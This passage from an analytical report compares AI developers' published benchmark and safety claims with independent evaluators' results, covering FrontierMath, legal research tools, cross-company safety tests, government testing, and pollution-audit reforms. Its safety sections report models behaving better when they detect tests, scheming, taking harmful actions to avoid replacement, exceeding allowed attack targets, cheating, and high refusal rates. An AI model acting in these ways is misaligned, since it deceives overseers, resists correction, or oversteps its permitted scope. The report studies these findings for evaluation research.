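*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), from a fellowship programme called SPAR, is the largest comparison that records whether the developer or the outside evaluator reported the higher score. Donahue compared 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores came mainly from LLM Stats, a site that gathers them from papers and announcements, and the outside scores came mainly from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself. According to SPAR, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6).

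The project set out to compare American and Chinese AI, and it found no significant difference in how much the two countries' developers over-reported (p = 0.29 and p = 0.13). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, so neither value is strong evidence of a difference, but they don't prove that the two groups are equally accurate.

The measured gap depends heavily on how well the two scores in each pair match. SPAR's *How We Built This* says the project checks whether both scores are for the same model variant, use the same version of the benchmark, and come from the same set-up, which includes prompts, scoring and tools. A pair is rated gold if it passes all three checks, silver if one is uncertain, and bronze if the set-ups are known to differ. The project discards pairs with different models or benchmarks, and describes its 194 pairs as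 verified.

The check on whether set-ups match is the hardest to trust. An AI model judges this when the settings aren't published, and they hardly ever are. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' entries included none. Neither a person nor an AI model can reliably tell from so little information whether two testers gave a model the same tools, so some of the 5.0 points probably comes from different set-ups.

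SPAR reports an audit of its own methods that found 27 problems. The most serious included a tendency to select the reasoning variant when a model had several, rules of thumb for putting scores on a common scale, and an arbitrary cut-off for outliers. The cut-off matters because a tail of very large gaps pulls up the average.

The interval around the 5.0 points implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the outsider's score would be higher than the developer's in about a third of the pairs. The interval may be too narrow, because several pairs can come from the same model or developer, so their gaps may not be independent.

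SPAR also contradicts itself about the size of the average gap. Its example of a matched pair is a model called MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA-Diamond according to the developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The caption calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the overall average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0 points. The caption may be left over from an earlier analysis, which would fit with the two p-values. Or it may describe the usual pair rather than the average, since most gaps can be near zero when a few are large. In that case, 5.0 points is a poor guide to any single score, and it would be more useful to ask whether that score is one of the many with small gaps or the few with large ones.

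SPAR and Epoch AI both found that developers' scores tend to be higher than independent ones, so their results don't really conflict. Epoch AI looked at leading models on one simple test under controlled conditions, while SPAR used much looser controls across a mix of 15 benchmarks. However, the 5.0 points can't be read as a measure of developers' bias.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, matched 824 scores from Artificial Analysis with developers' scores for the same models on 13 benchmarks, more than four times SPAR's sample. They studied how repeated measurements affect rankings, not which source reports higher scores, but subtracting one set of scores from the other would give a signed gap.

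### Disagreements without a direction

Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5%.

The differences are unsigned, so this result does not mean that half of all developers' claims fail an outside check. A developer who reports 5 points too much counts the same as one who reports 5 points too little, and so do two outside evaluators who differ by 5 points.

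Counting the pairs of scores that differ by more than 5 points, without recording which score is higher, is almost useless for detecting bias. If the gaps followed a bell curve with the same spread as SPAR's, about 68% of pairs would differ by more than 5 points when developers' scores ran 5 points high on average, compared with about 64% when there was no bias.

Sampling error does not fully explain the count. If the threshold means 5 percentage points, random error alone would put 52% of comparisons over it only if each score had a standard error of about 5.5 points, roughly twice what Epoch AI found on GPQA-Diamond. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in set-up.

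### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known gap in AI involves all of these difficulties and a conflict of interest. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had solved 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

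On the same day, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a held-back set. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians had not known about.

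OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the model and got about 10%, while the smaller o4-mini scored 15% to 19%. OpenAI's own score for o3 was 15 points higher than Epoch AI's, or 2.5 times as large, but almost everything about the two tests was different, so the choice of evaluator may not explain the whole gap.

OpenAI's o3 model changed between its December preview and its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, found the released version did significantly worse on its tests than the preview.

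The computing power had changed too. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying in December that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched the one Epoch AI later got. More computing power or a better set-up can explain the difference between OpenAI's two scores, but access to the problems can't, because OpenAI had the same access for both.

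Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives two more possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, and it may have tested on 180 problems from an early version of the benchmark instead of the 290 that Epoch AI used.

The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap, assuming the 290 problems include all of the earlier 180. The released model's score of 10% on the 290 means it solved 29. Even if all 29 were among the 180, it would have scored only 16% on those, so at least 9 of the 15 points must come from something else.

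Epoch AI's own settings may have lowered o3's score a little. In November 2025 it raised its limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem tenfold, to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because newer models kept reaching it. The limit was presumably about 100,000 tokens when it tested o3.

None of this shows whether OpenAI's access to the problems inflated its scores. If it did, Epoch AI's score would be inflated as well, because OpenAI had seen most of the problems Epoch AI used. The 50 held-back solutions were meant to allow a cleaner test, but 50 problems are too few for a precise one. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the margin of error on the difference between its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 is about 13 points. Memorisation would have to account for half the model's score before such a test could reliably detect it.

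Epoch AI published a score less than half as high as the one its funder had advertised. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, and the score Epoch published was also unflattering, at 2% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Both cases are good signs about Epoch, but they don't show what evaluators less resistant to pressure do when a developer pays them.

*Why the Leaderboard Lies*, a guide to reading benchmark scores, reports that Epoch AI issued a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026 after its own audit found errors in 42% of the problems. So neither the 25% nor the 10% is a reliable measure of what o3 could do, though the 10% is closer to what a customer would have got in April 2025.

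### One outsider, two gaps

By September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, models could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but the dispute over set-ups continued. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared successive versions of the launch announcement.

OpenAI reported Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the published version. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model independently and got 99.9% with an especially powerful scaffold and 63% with the benchmark's standard scaffold. The gap between OpenAI's published score and the independent result is therefore about 0.1 or 37 points, depending on the scaffold.

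Both figures are correct. The first confirms that OpenAI reported its result accurately. The second is the right one for comparing Astra with models that ran on the standard scaffold, where Astra still scored well above every other public model.

The announcement also shows that a claimed lead can change while the developer's own score stays the same. Astra's score on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier remained 97.6%, but the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% in the announcement's first version to 78% and then 83%. Astra's lead therefore went from about 10 percentage points to 20 and then to 15. These figures all fit a test of 41 problems, in which case the lead went from four problems to eight and then to six.

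OpenAI told Forlini that the changes were corrections, and that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Some of the changes helped rivals. But according to the announcement, each score is the highest of several results obtained at different effort settings.

### Coding scores that fell and one that held

Some apparent gaps disappear when one looks for the developer's original claim. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in July 2025, *Grok 4* (2025), doesn't list a SWE-bench score, so there is no developer's figure to compare with the 58.6% that Vals AI later measured (Vals AI's *Grok 4*). The apparent fall of at least 13 points comes from comparing that result with leaked scores of 72% to 75%, which TestingCatalog's *Grok 4 benchmarks leak with 45% score on Humanity Last Exam* reported shortly before the launch. Those scores were for a variant called Grok 4 Code.

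Where xAI did make a claim, independent tests supported it. xAI reported a GPQA score of 87.5% for Grok 4, according to Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4*, while Vals AI measured 88.1% and Epoch AI measured 87.0%. The ARC Prize Foundation also confirmed xAI's results on the foundation's benchmark, using problems xAI had not seen, Scientific American reports.

A month later xAI did publish a coding score, 70.8% on SWE-bench Verified for its cheaper model Grok Code Fast 1. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that the score came from an internal system. Vals AI's *Grok Code Fast* (2025) covers three coding benchmarks and finds the model significantly worse than Grok 4 in general. If that was also true on SWE-bench, Vals AI's score for it would be below Grok 4's 58.6%, and the gap would be more than 12 points.

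Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more direct case. Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 77.2% and Vals AI reported 69.8%, a gap of 7.4 points, according to *Claude Sonnet 5*, an article on the blog of the software company Verdent. Changing the scaffold has moved other models' scores on this benchmark by more than that, so a difference in scaffolds could explain the whole gap.

Vals AI's score for Claude Fable 5 nearly matched Anthropic's. Tech Jack Solutions gives the company's figure as 95.5%, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives 95.0%, plus or minus 1 point, with the model at its maximum effort setting. The match shows that Anthropic reported its result accurately, but not that the model can repair 95% of real software faults. Both scores are far above 84%, which is roughly the highest honest score possible if nobody can honestly pass the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in the benchmark.

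Even the number of tasks varies. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark has 500, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses the 484 that run properly on its systems, and OpenAI used 477 for o3 and o4-mini. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% on the full 500, if it failed the 23 missing tasks, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. Tasks that are awkward to run aren't necessarily hard to solve, so the real effect is probably smaller.

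| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Outsider's score | Gap (points) | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% | 15 | Model version, computing power, problems and probably scaffold |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, powerful scaffold | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.1 | Little |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | 99.99% | 63% | 37 | Scaffold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 69.8% | 7.4 | Probably scaffold |
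| Claude Fable 5, SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 | Unclear |
| Grok 4, GPQA-Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% and 88.1% | 0.5 and −0.6 | Little |

These cases are not a random sample, since people write about a gap when it is large or when the model is famous. Still, they suggest that the size of the gap is related to differences in set-up. The gaps were under a point where the two set-ups were alike, and the largest occurred where the set-ups obviously differed.

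LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compares developers' coding claims with outside evidence, such as verified benchmarks and users' votes, and reports a correlation of 0.79 across 49 models. So developers' claims are a decent guide to which models are better at coding. But a correlation can't detect inflation that all developers share, because it would still be 0.79 if every developer added 5 points to its score.

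### What 5 points does to a lead of 3

Most buyers care less about a model's score than about whether it beats the alternative. If $L$ is the claimed lead and $b$ is the number of points by which each published score is too high, then

$$\text{true lead} = L - (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{rival}})$$

Suppose a developer reports 83% for its new model and 80% for a rival, and the new model's score is 5 points too high, the average in SPAR. If the rival's score comes from an independent leaderboard and is accurate, the new model actually scores 78% and is 2 points behind. If the developer copied the rival's score from the rival's own announcement, and that score is also 5 points too high, the true scores are 78% and 75%, and the new model still leads by 3 points.

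So the average inflation matters only when one score is self-reported and the other comes from an outside evaluator. In a table made up entirely of self-reported scores, how much the inflation varies matters instead. With SPAR's standard deviation of 11 points for each model, the difference between two models' inflation has a standard deviation of about 15. If we take the outside scores as the truth and assume a bell curve, the model with a 3-point lead would be better only 58% of the time.

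That figure is too pessimistic, because SPAR's scatter includes the outsiders' errors and mismatched set-ups. On GPQA-Diamond, the seven gaps have a standard deviation of only 1 point, and the same calculation gives 98%. A buyer can therefore take a 3-point lead on a simple multiple-choice test fairly seriously, but should want an outsider to test both models before believing the same lead on a coding benchmark.

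Very small leads may not hold even when the same tester repeats the test. Lin and Lin split models' saved answers to mathematics competitions into two halves and looked for pairs of models that both scored at least 95% in the first half and differed by one answer. In the second half, the model that had trailed scored higher in 8 of the 32 comparisons.

### Why points can't be set beside the ratio from education

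SPAR's 5.0 points are not directly comparable with the ratio of 1.7 that Wolf and colleagues found for school programmes. Comparing them would make AI developers look far more trustworthy than educational publishers, because a score that rises from 75% to 80% has gone up by a factor of only 1.07.

But the 1.7 is a ratio of effects, while a benchmark score is a level. The nearest thing to an effect in AI is the gain over an earlier model, and the same 5 points can change that gain by very different amounts:

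| Claimed gain | Inflation in the new score | Inflation in the old score | True gain | Ratio of claimed to true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 30 points | 5 | 0 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 10 points | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |

Standard deviations don't provide a common unit either. Education studies can use the spread of pupils' scores, but a benchmark has no pupils, and the spread of scores between models depends on the choice of models.

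Percentage points aren't comparable across the scale. Raising a score from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while raising it from 90% to 95% removes half of them. As with memorised questions, scores near the top of the scale have little room to be inflated, so a nearly solved benchmark will show small gaps however developers behave.

Calculating a ratio like the one from education would require four scores for each claim, because the developer and an outside evaluator would each need to test both the new model and the old one. The outside evaluator would need to use the same scaffold and tasks for both models. Most launch announcements already include the developer's two scores, so only the outside evaluator's scores are missing.

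## How large the gap is for claims about AI safety and reliability

Nobody seems to have published a pooled estimate of the evaluator gap for claims that AI models are safe or reliable. SPAR could calculate an average for capability claims because developers and outsiders had run the same 15 benchmarks. Safety testers mostly write their own tests, so two results for one model usually measure different things, and many safety claims aren't quantified. Poor elicitation by an outsider also biases the comparison in the opposite direction from capability claims, because it makes a safety claim look confirmed.

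That leaves individual cases in which a developer and an outsider addressed roughly the same question.

### Legal research tools

AI models sometimes state falsehoods as if they were facts, which researchers call hallucination. Courts have reprimanded lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Companies that sell AI tools for legal research said they had largely solved the problem by having the tools search a legal database and base their answers on the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the technique reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's AI tool "to nearly zero", but neither company published evidence for its claim.

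In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked three of these tools 202 legal questions and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. They registered the questions beforehand, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools had got wrong.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
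|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 46% |

The last column is derived from the others. It matters most for Ask Practical Law AI, which hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it so rarely gave a complete answer.

The 33% result for Westlaw's tool contradicts the executive's claim of "nearly zero." With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, and even the low end, 27%, is far above any reasonable reading of that claim. If the claim means roughly 0%, the evaluator gap is about 33 points.

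The LexisNexis case is less clear. The company later said it had promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that its answers were perfect. A link to a real case that doesn't support the answer would be consistent with that promise but fail the researchers' test, so the advertisement could be literally true. However, a lawyer reading it would probably expect the linked case to support the answer.

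The questions were harder than a random sample of lawyers' questions might be. Seventy concerned points of law that had changed or that differed between courts, and 22 contained a false premise. But the tools did best on the questions with false premises, and they also hallucinated often on ordinary research questions. Westlaw's answers were longer, at 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If errors were spread evenly through the text and Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, it would have hallucinated in about 31% of its complete answers instead of 21%. Length may explain nearly half of the difference between the two tools, but even 21% is far above the claimed rate of nearly zero.

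All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that answered without a database, so a weaker claim would have been accurate. The two Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated less partly because they answered fewer questions, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after Magesh and colleagues had released their first results. All the tests date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis has since replaced the version tested. The figures are therefore evidence about the claims made then, not about today's products.

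### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the two assessments took place at the same time, which should have made it harder for either company to retaliate for an unwelcome result.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy without web access. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones.

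The false answers were not news. In its system card for o3 (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI had already given the model's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as 49% right and 51% wrong. Those figures add up to 100%, so o3 hardly ever declined to answer. The cross-test added a rival that behaved differently. OpenAI found that the ratio of right to wrong answers on SimpleQA was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so a model that declined 70% of the questions would compare with o3 roughly like this:

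| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| A model with the same ratio that declines 70% | 15% | 15% | 70% |

The second model is more than three times better than o3 when scored by the share of wrong answers, but more than three times worse when scored by the share of right ones. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay attention to the refusals. This advice is reasonable, but it also serves OpenAI's interests, since its own models seldom refuse.

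OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, mostly did well in Anthropic's tests. VentureBeat reports that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 more susceptible to misuse. OpenAI said the favourable results for o3 matched its own, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. Anthropic also tested behaviour that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

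These tests could be biased against the developer that made them, unlike a school programme's home-made test, which tends to favour the programme. For one test, OpenAI's testers searched for conversations that made particular models break their instructions, then replayed them to other models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all conversations, but on different ones. A test made up only of conversations the first model failed will make the second look completely safe. OpenAI expected Claude to do better than o3 on this test for this reason, and it did. The bias can reverse if a developer trains its next model on those failures, because that model will then do well on a test that the developer's rivals have never seen.

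OpenAI also built most of its 13 tests of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer doesn't want) by trying to catch its own smaller models doing it, but it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. OpenAI warned against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison. Neither company was checking a figure the other had published, so the exercise can't be used to estimate an evaluator gap.

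### Outside findings in developers' own reports

Some developers publish outsiders' findings in their own safety reports. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, includes an unfavourable one from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that, of all the models it had examined, Muse Spark most often recognised that it was being tested. The model sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning and gave the safety test as a reason to behave well.

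If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, developers and independent evaluators will both get results that are too favorable. The evaluator gap will then be close to zero, as it is when both use the same contaminated benchmark.

Meta searched Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. It found them in 17.6% of attempts on public tests and 1.0% of attempts on internal tests that Meta had never discussed publicly. The model's training data may have included information about the public tests, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic.

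In its summary, Meta says that awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. The 20 include evaluations where the model showed no suspicion. Meta compared suspicious and unsuspicious attempts on ten evaluations, and the three with a significant difference were all among the six public ones. Awareness therefore affected half of the public evaluations, a much higher share than 3 in 20.

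The effect on the scores still seems small. If the model voices suspicion in a share $a$ of attempts and scores $s_a$ on those and $s_u$ on the rest, suspicion raises the overall score by at most

$$a\,(s_a - s_u)$$

if it caused the whole difference. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines questions that can't be answered, Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 8.5% of attempts. It declined correctly in 82% of those and 57% of the others, so the overall score was about 2 points too high. The same calculation gives about 1 point and 0.3 points for the other two tests. Meta notes that a model can also recognise a test without writing so, in which case the true effect could be larger. Or the questions that look most like tests may just be easier, which would make it smaller.

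Apollo found that Muse Spark schemed at limited rates in realistic settings, but much more when Apollo gave it a strong goal and a good opportunity. Meta published both findings, along with an unfavourable result from its own tests. These used simulated office scenarios in which a model could protect its goals or avoid replacement only by doing harm. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of them, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Meta couldn't check whether the rival models had recognised the test, because their developers don't reveal the models' full reasoning.

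The claims about hacking ability depend more on elicitation. Meta judged Muse Spark's risk in this area to be moderate or lower, partly because the model was less capable than its rivals. Meta reports that the model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Irregular's own tests of the model. Meta used only ten scenarios, and a model that solves one such scenario in ten on average would still fail all ten about 35% of the time, so the zero is weak evidence of inability.

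For CyBench, another hacking benchmark, Meta compared its own measurement of 65.4% with the 93.0% that Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had a strong incentive to get the best score it could from its model, while Meta could make a reassuring comparison without a similar effort. Anthropic had also used only 37 of the 40 challenges, but Claude would have scored 86% even if it had failed the other three, so the omission doesn't undermine Meta's conclusion.

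An outside tester sometimes finds a problem it wasn't looking for. OpenAI disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had contacted it in August 2026 about a routine test of hacking ability on simulated networks. The institute identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. METR had also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often, so two outside testers had seen it ignore limits in different tests.

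### US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has compared several Chinese developers' claims with its own results. DeepSeek's figures for its V4 Pro model put it level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI concluded in May 2026 that V4 was about eight months behind.

The developer's scores were not false. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, and the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI singles out three that DeepSeek had not reported and on which V4 did worse. They cover abstract reasoning, hacking, and translating software into other programming languages. Averaging CAISI's own scores shows how much the choice matters:

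| Benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that DeepSeek had not reported | 40.7% | 56.3% | −15.7 |
| The other six | 87.8% | 87.2% | +0.7 |

DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it. The other six tests may also have become too easy to separate the two models, since both scored over 90% on all three mathematics tests. Memorised answers could have helped too, because the software-translation and abstract-reasoning tests are not public. CAISI's results don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

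CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop any on which V4 did well, but that doesn't make the set neutral. V4 fell behind on three benchmarks, two of which CAISI developed. Those three carried half of the weight because CAISI weighted five subject areas equally and two of the areas had only one benchmark each. The weighting is defensible, but a different one could have produced a shorter lag.

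The Chinese company Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on standard coding benchmarks, with ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model in July 2026 and agreed in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on an unpublished software-translation test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, well below Claude Opus 4.8's 60.7% and significantly below the older Claude Opus 4.6.

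CAISI took care to avoid creating a gap through poor testing. It reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, used Z.ai's recommended settings, and used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests. Mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt, so an outside evaluator who used a standard one could easily have accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

Z.ai had published no results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards against misuse, or whether outsiders could hijack it when it worked as an agent, so CAISI had no claims to contradict in these areas. CAISI's hijacking result was favorable to Z.ai, since none of the publicly available attacks succeeded. Across the models that outsiders have re-tested, published protections against misuse have generally held up only partly.

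Even government testers' scores for the same model can differ. In that assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. TechInformed reports that it scored 24% in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI and its British counterpart published later that month. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, in 41 tasks. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. A developer could truthfully describe these results as either progress or reassurance.

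CAISI has no commercial stake in these models, but the US government has a political one. When NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI had found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. This finding doesn't measure an evaluator gap, because it compares DeepSeek with American models rather than with DeepSeek's own claims. CAISI has also published findings favourable to DeepSeek, despite the government's political stake. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

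Governments choose what to publish, too. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

### Topics that developers leave out

Z.ai reported nothing on safety, and developers in general report little about their models' social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on how fully each covered seven social impact topics. Scores ranged from 0 for no mention to 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

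The scores measure how much each side reported, not whether its results were right or flattering. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues scored developers' release reports on all seven topics and gave a 0 for any topic a report omitted. They found outsiders' studies by searching for each topic, so a researcher who studied bias and ignored electricity use probably didn't lower the outsiders' average.

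Results vary widely by topic. The developers' scores in the table are averages over the 186 release reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures. They cover only what developers published at launch, and their overall average is lower still, at 0.56.

| Topic | Developers' detail at launch (0 to 3) | What outsiders add |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive or harmful content | 0.91 | Broad, detailed coverage |
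| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | Broad, detailed coverage |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | Broad, detailed coverage |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | Limited by what developers disclose |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | Limited by what developers disclose |
| Privacy | 0.28 | Held back by a lack of reliable methods |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.12 | Almost nothing |

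Outside evaluation makes up for developers' silence on only some topics. An outsider can test a finished model for bias, but can't work out how much electricity its training used unless the developer reveals something about the hardware.

Developers used to report more on environmental costs. Their average score was 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, when the study included only four models, and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, when it included eleven. They can't have lost the ability to measure these costs in three years. One employee of a developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product or if regulation requires them. This is selective reporting by topic, and without a developer's result, the gap can't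 be calculated.

### Which cases reach the public

Of these cases, only the claim about Westlaw's tool looks like plain exaggeration. The disagreement with LexisNexis is largely about what the promise covered. The disagreements with DeepSeek and Z.ai are about which benchmarks to count, and self-interest probably played some part in them.

These cases are a poor guide to what is typical, because people had reasons to choose them. Magesh and colleagues tested legal tools whose makers had promised a great deal, and the US government tests the models of a rival country. Both choices make large gaps more likely. Chance also makes the gap look larger when only the most striking result gets attention. If 20 developers all made accurate claims and outsiders' results scattered around them with a standard deviation of 5 points, the largest gap would still be about 9 points. Picking out the most striking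 result in this way could explain a modest gap, but not one of 33 points.

System cards have the opposite problem, since the developer usually decides which outsiders to invite and which of their findings to publish. Meta published Apollo's unwelcome result, but readers cannot tell how many unwelcome results other companies left out. Averaging the two kinds of case would not reliably cancel these errors, because the size of each is unknown.

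Results that agree with the developer's also get less attention than results that disagree. CAISI opened its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 with the eight-month lag, and used one sentence, in a passage about setting up the model, to say that it had reproduced the developer's score.

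## What makes an evaluation independent in practice

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and not in another. The people who vote on Chatbot Arena have no stake in the models they judge, but developers could choose which scores of unreleased versions to make public. Epoch AI published an unflattering score for OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI owned most of the test problems. So it helps to ask who selects the evaluator, who pays, who chooses the outcome measure, who grants access, who publishes the results and who checks the evaluator's work.

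Taking one of these decisions away from the developer should remove a particular source of inflation, though the evidence that it does is uneven. The best evidence is a randomised experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

| Decision | What a developer who controls it can do | Evidence that outside control helps |
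|---|---|---|
| Selecting the evaluator | Hire one with a reputation for leniency | Random assignment was part of the Gujarat reform |
| Paying | Make future income depend on a good report | Central payment was part of the same reform |
| Choosing the outcome measure | Test what only its own users have practised | Self-made school tests add 0.24 to 0.32 SD within the same study |
| Granting access | Keep weaknesses out of sight, or leave the outsider with a poor set-up | Individual cases only |
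| Publishing | Shelve disappointing results | Journals overstated 12 older antidepressants' effects by 32% compared with the regulator's files |
| Checking the evaluator | Benefit from careless or biased work that nobody notices | Random re-checks were part of the Gujarat reform |

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring a yearly audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. An outside firm visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported the readings to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

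The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and factories in the experiment's comparison group paid about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

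Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work plus a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
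- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The colleges weren't allowed to audit factories of this type themselves, so they had no business to win by discrediting the auditors.

The accuracy score began with the error on each pollutant $p$. If the auditor reported a concentration $a_p$, the re-check found $b_p$, and re-check readings for that pollutant had a standard deviation of $s_p$, then

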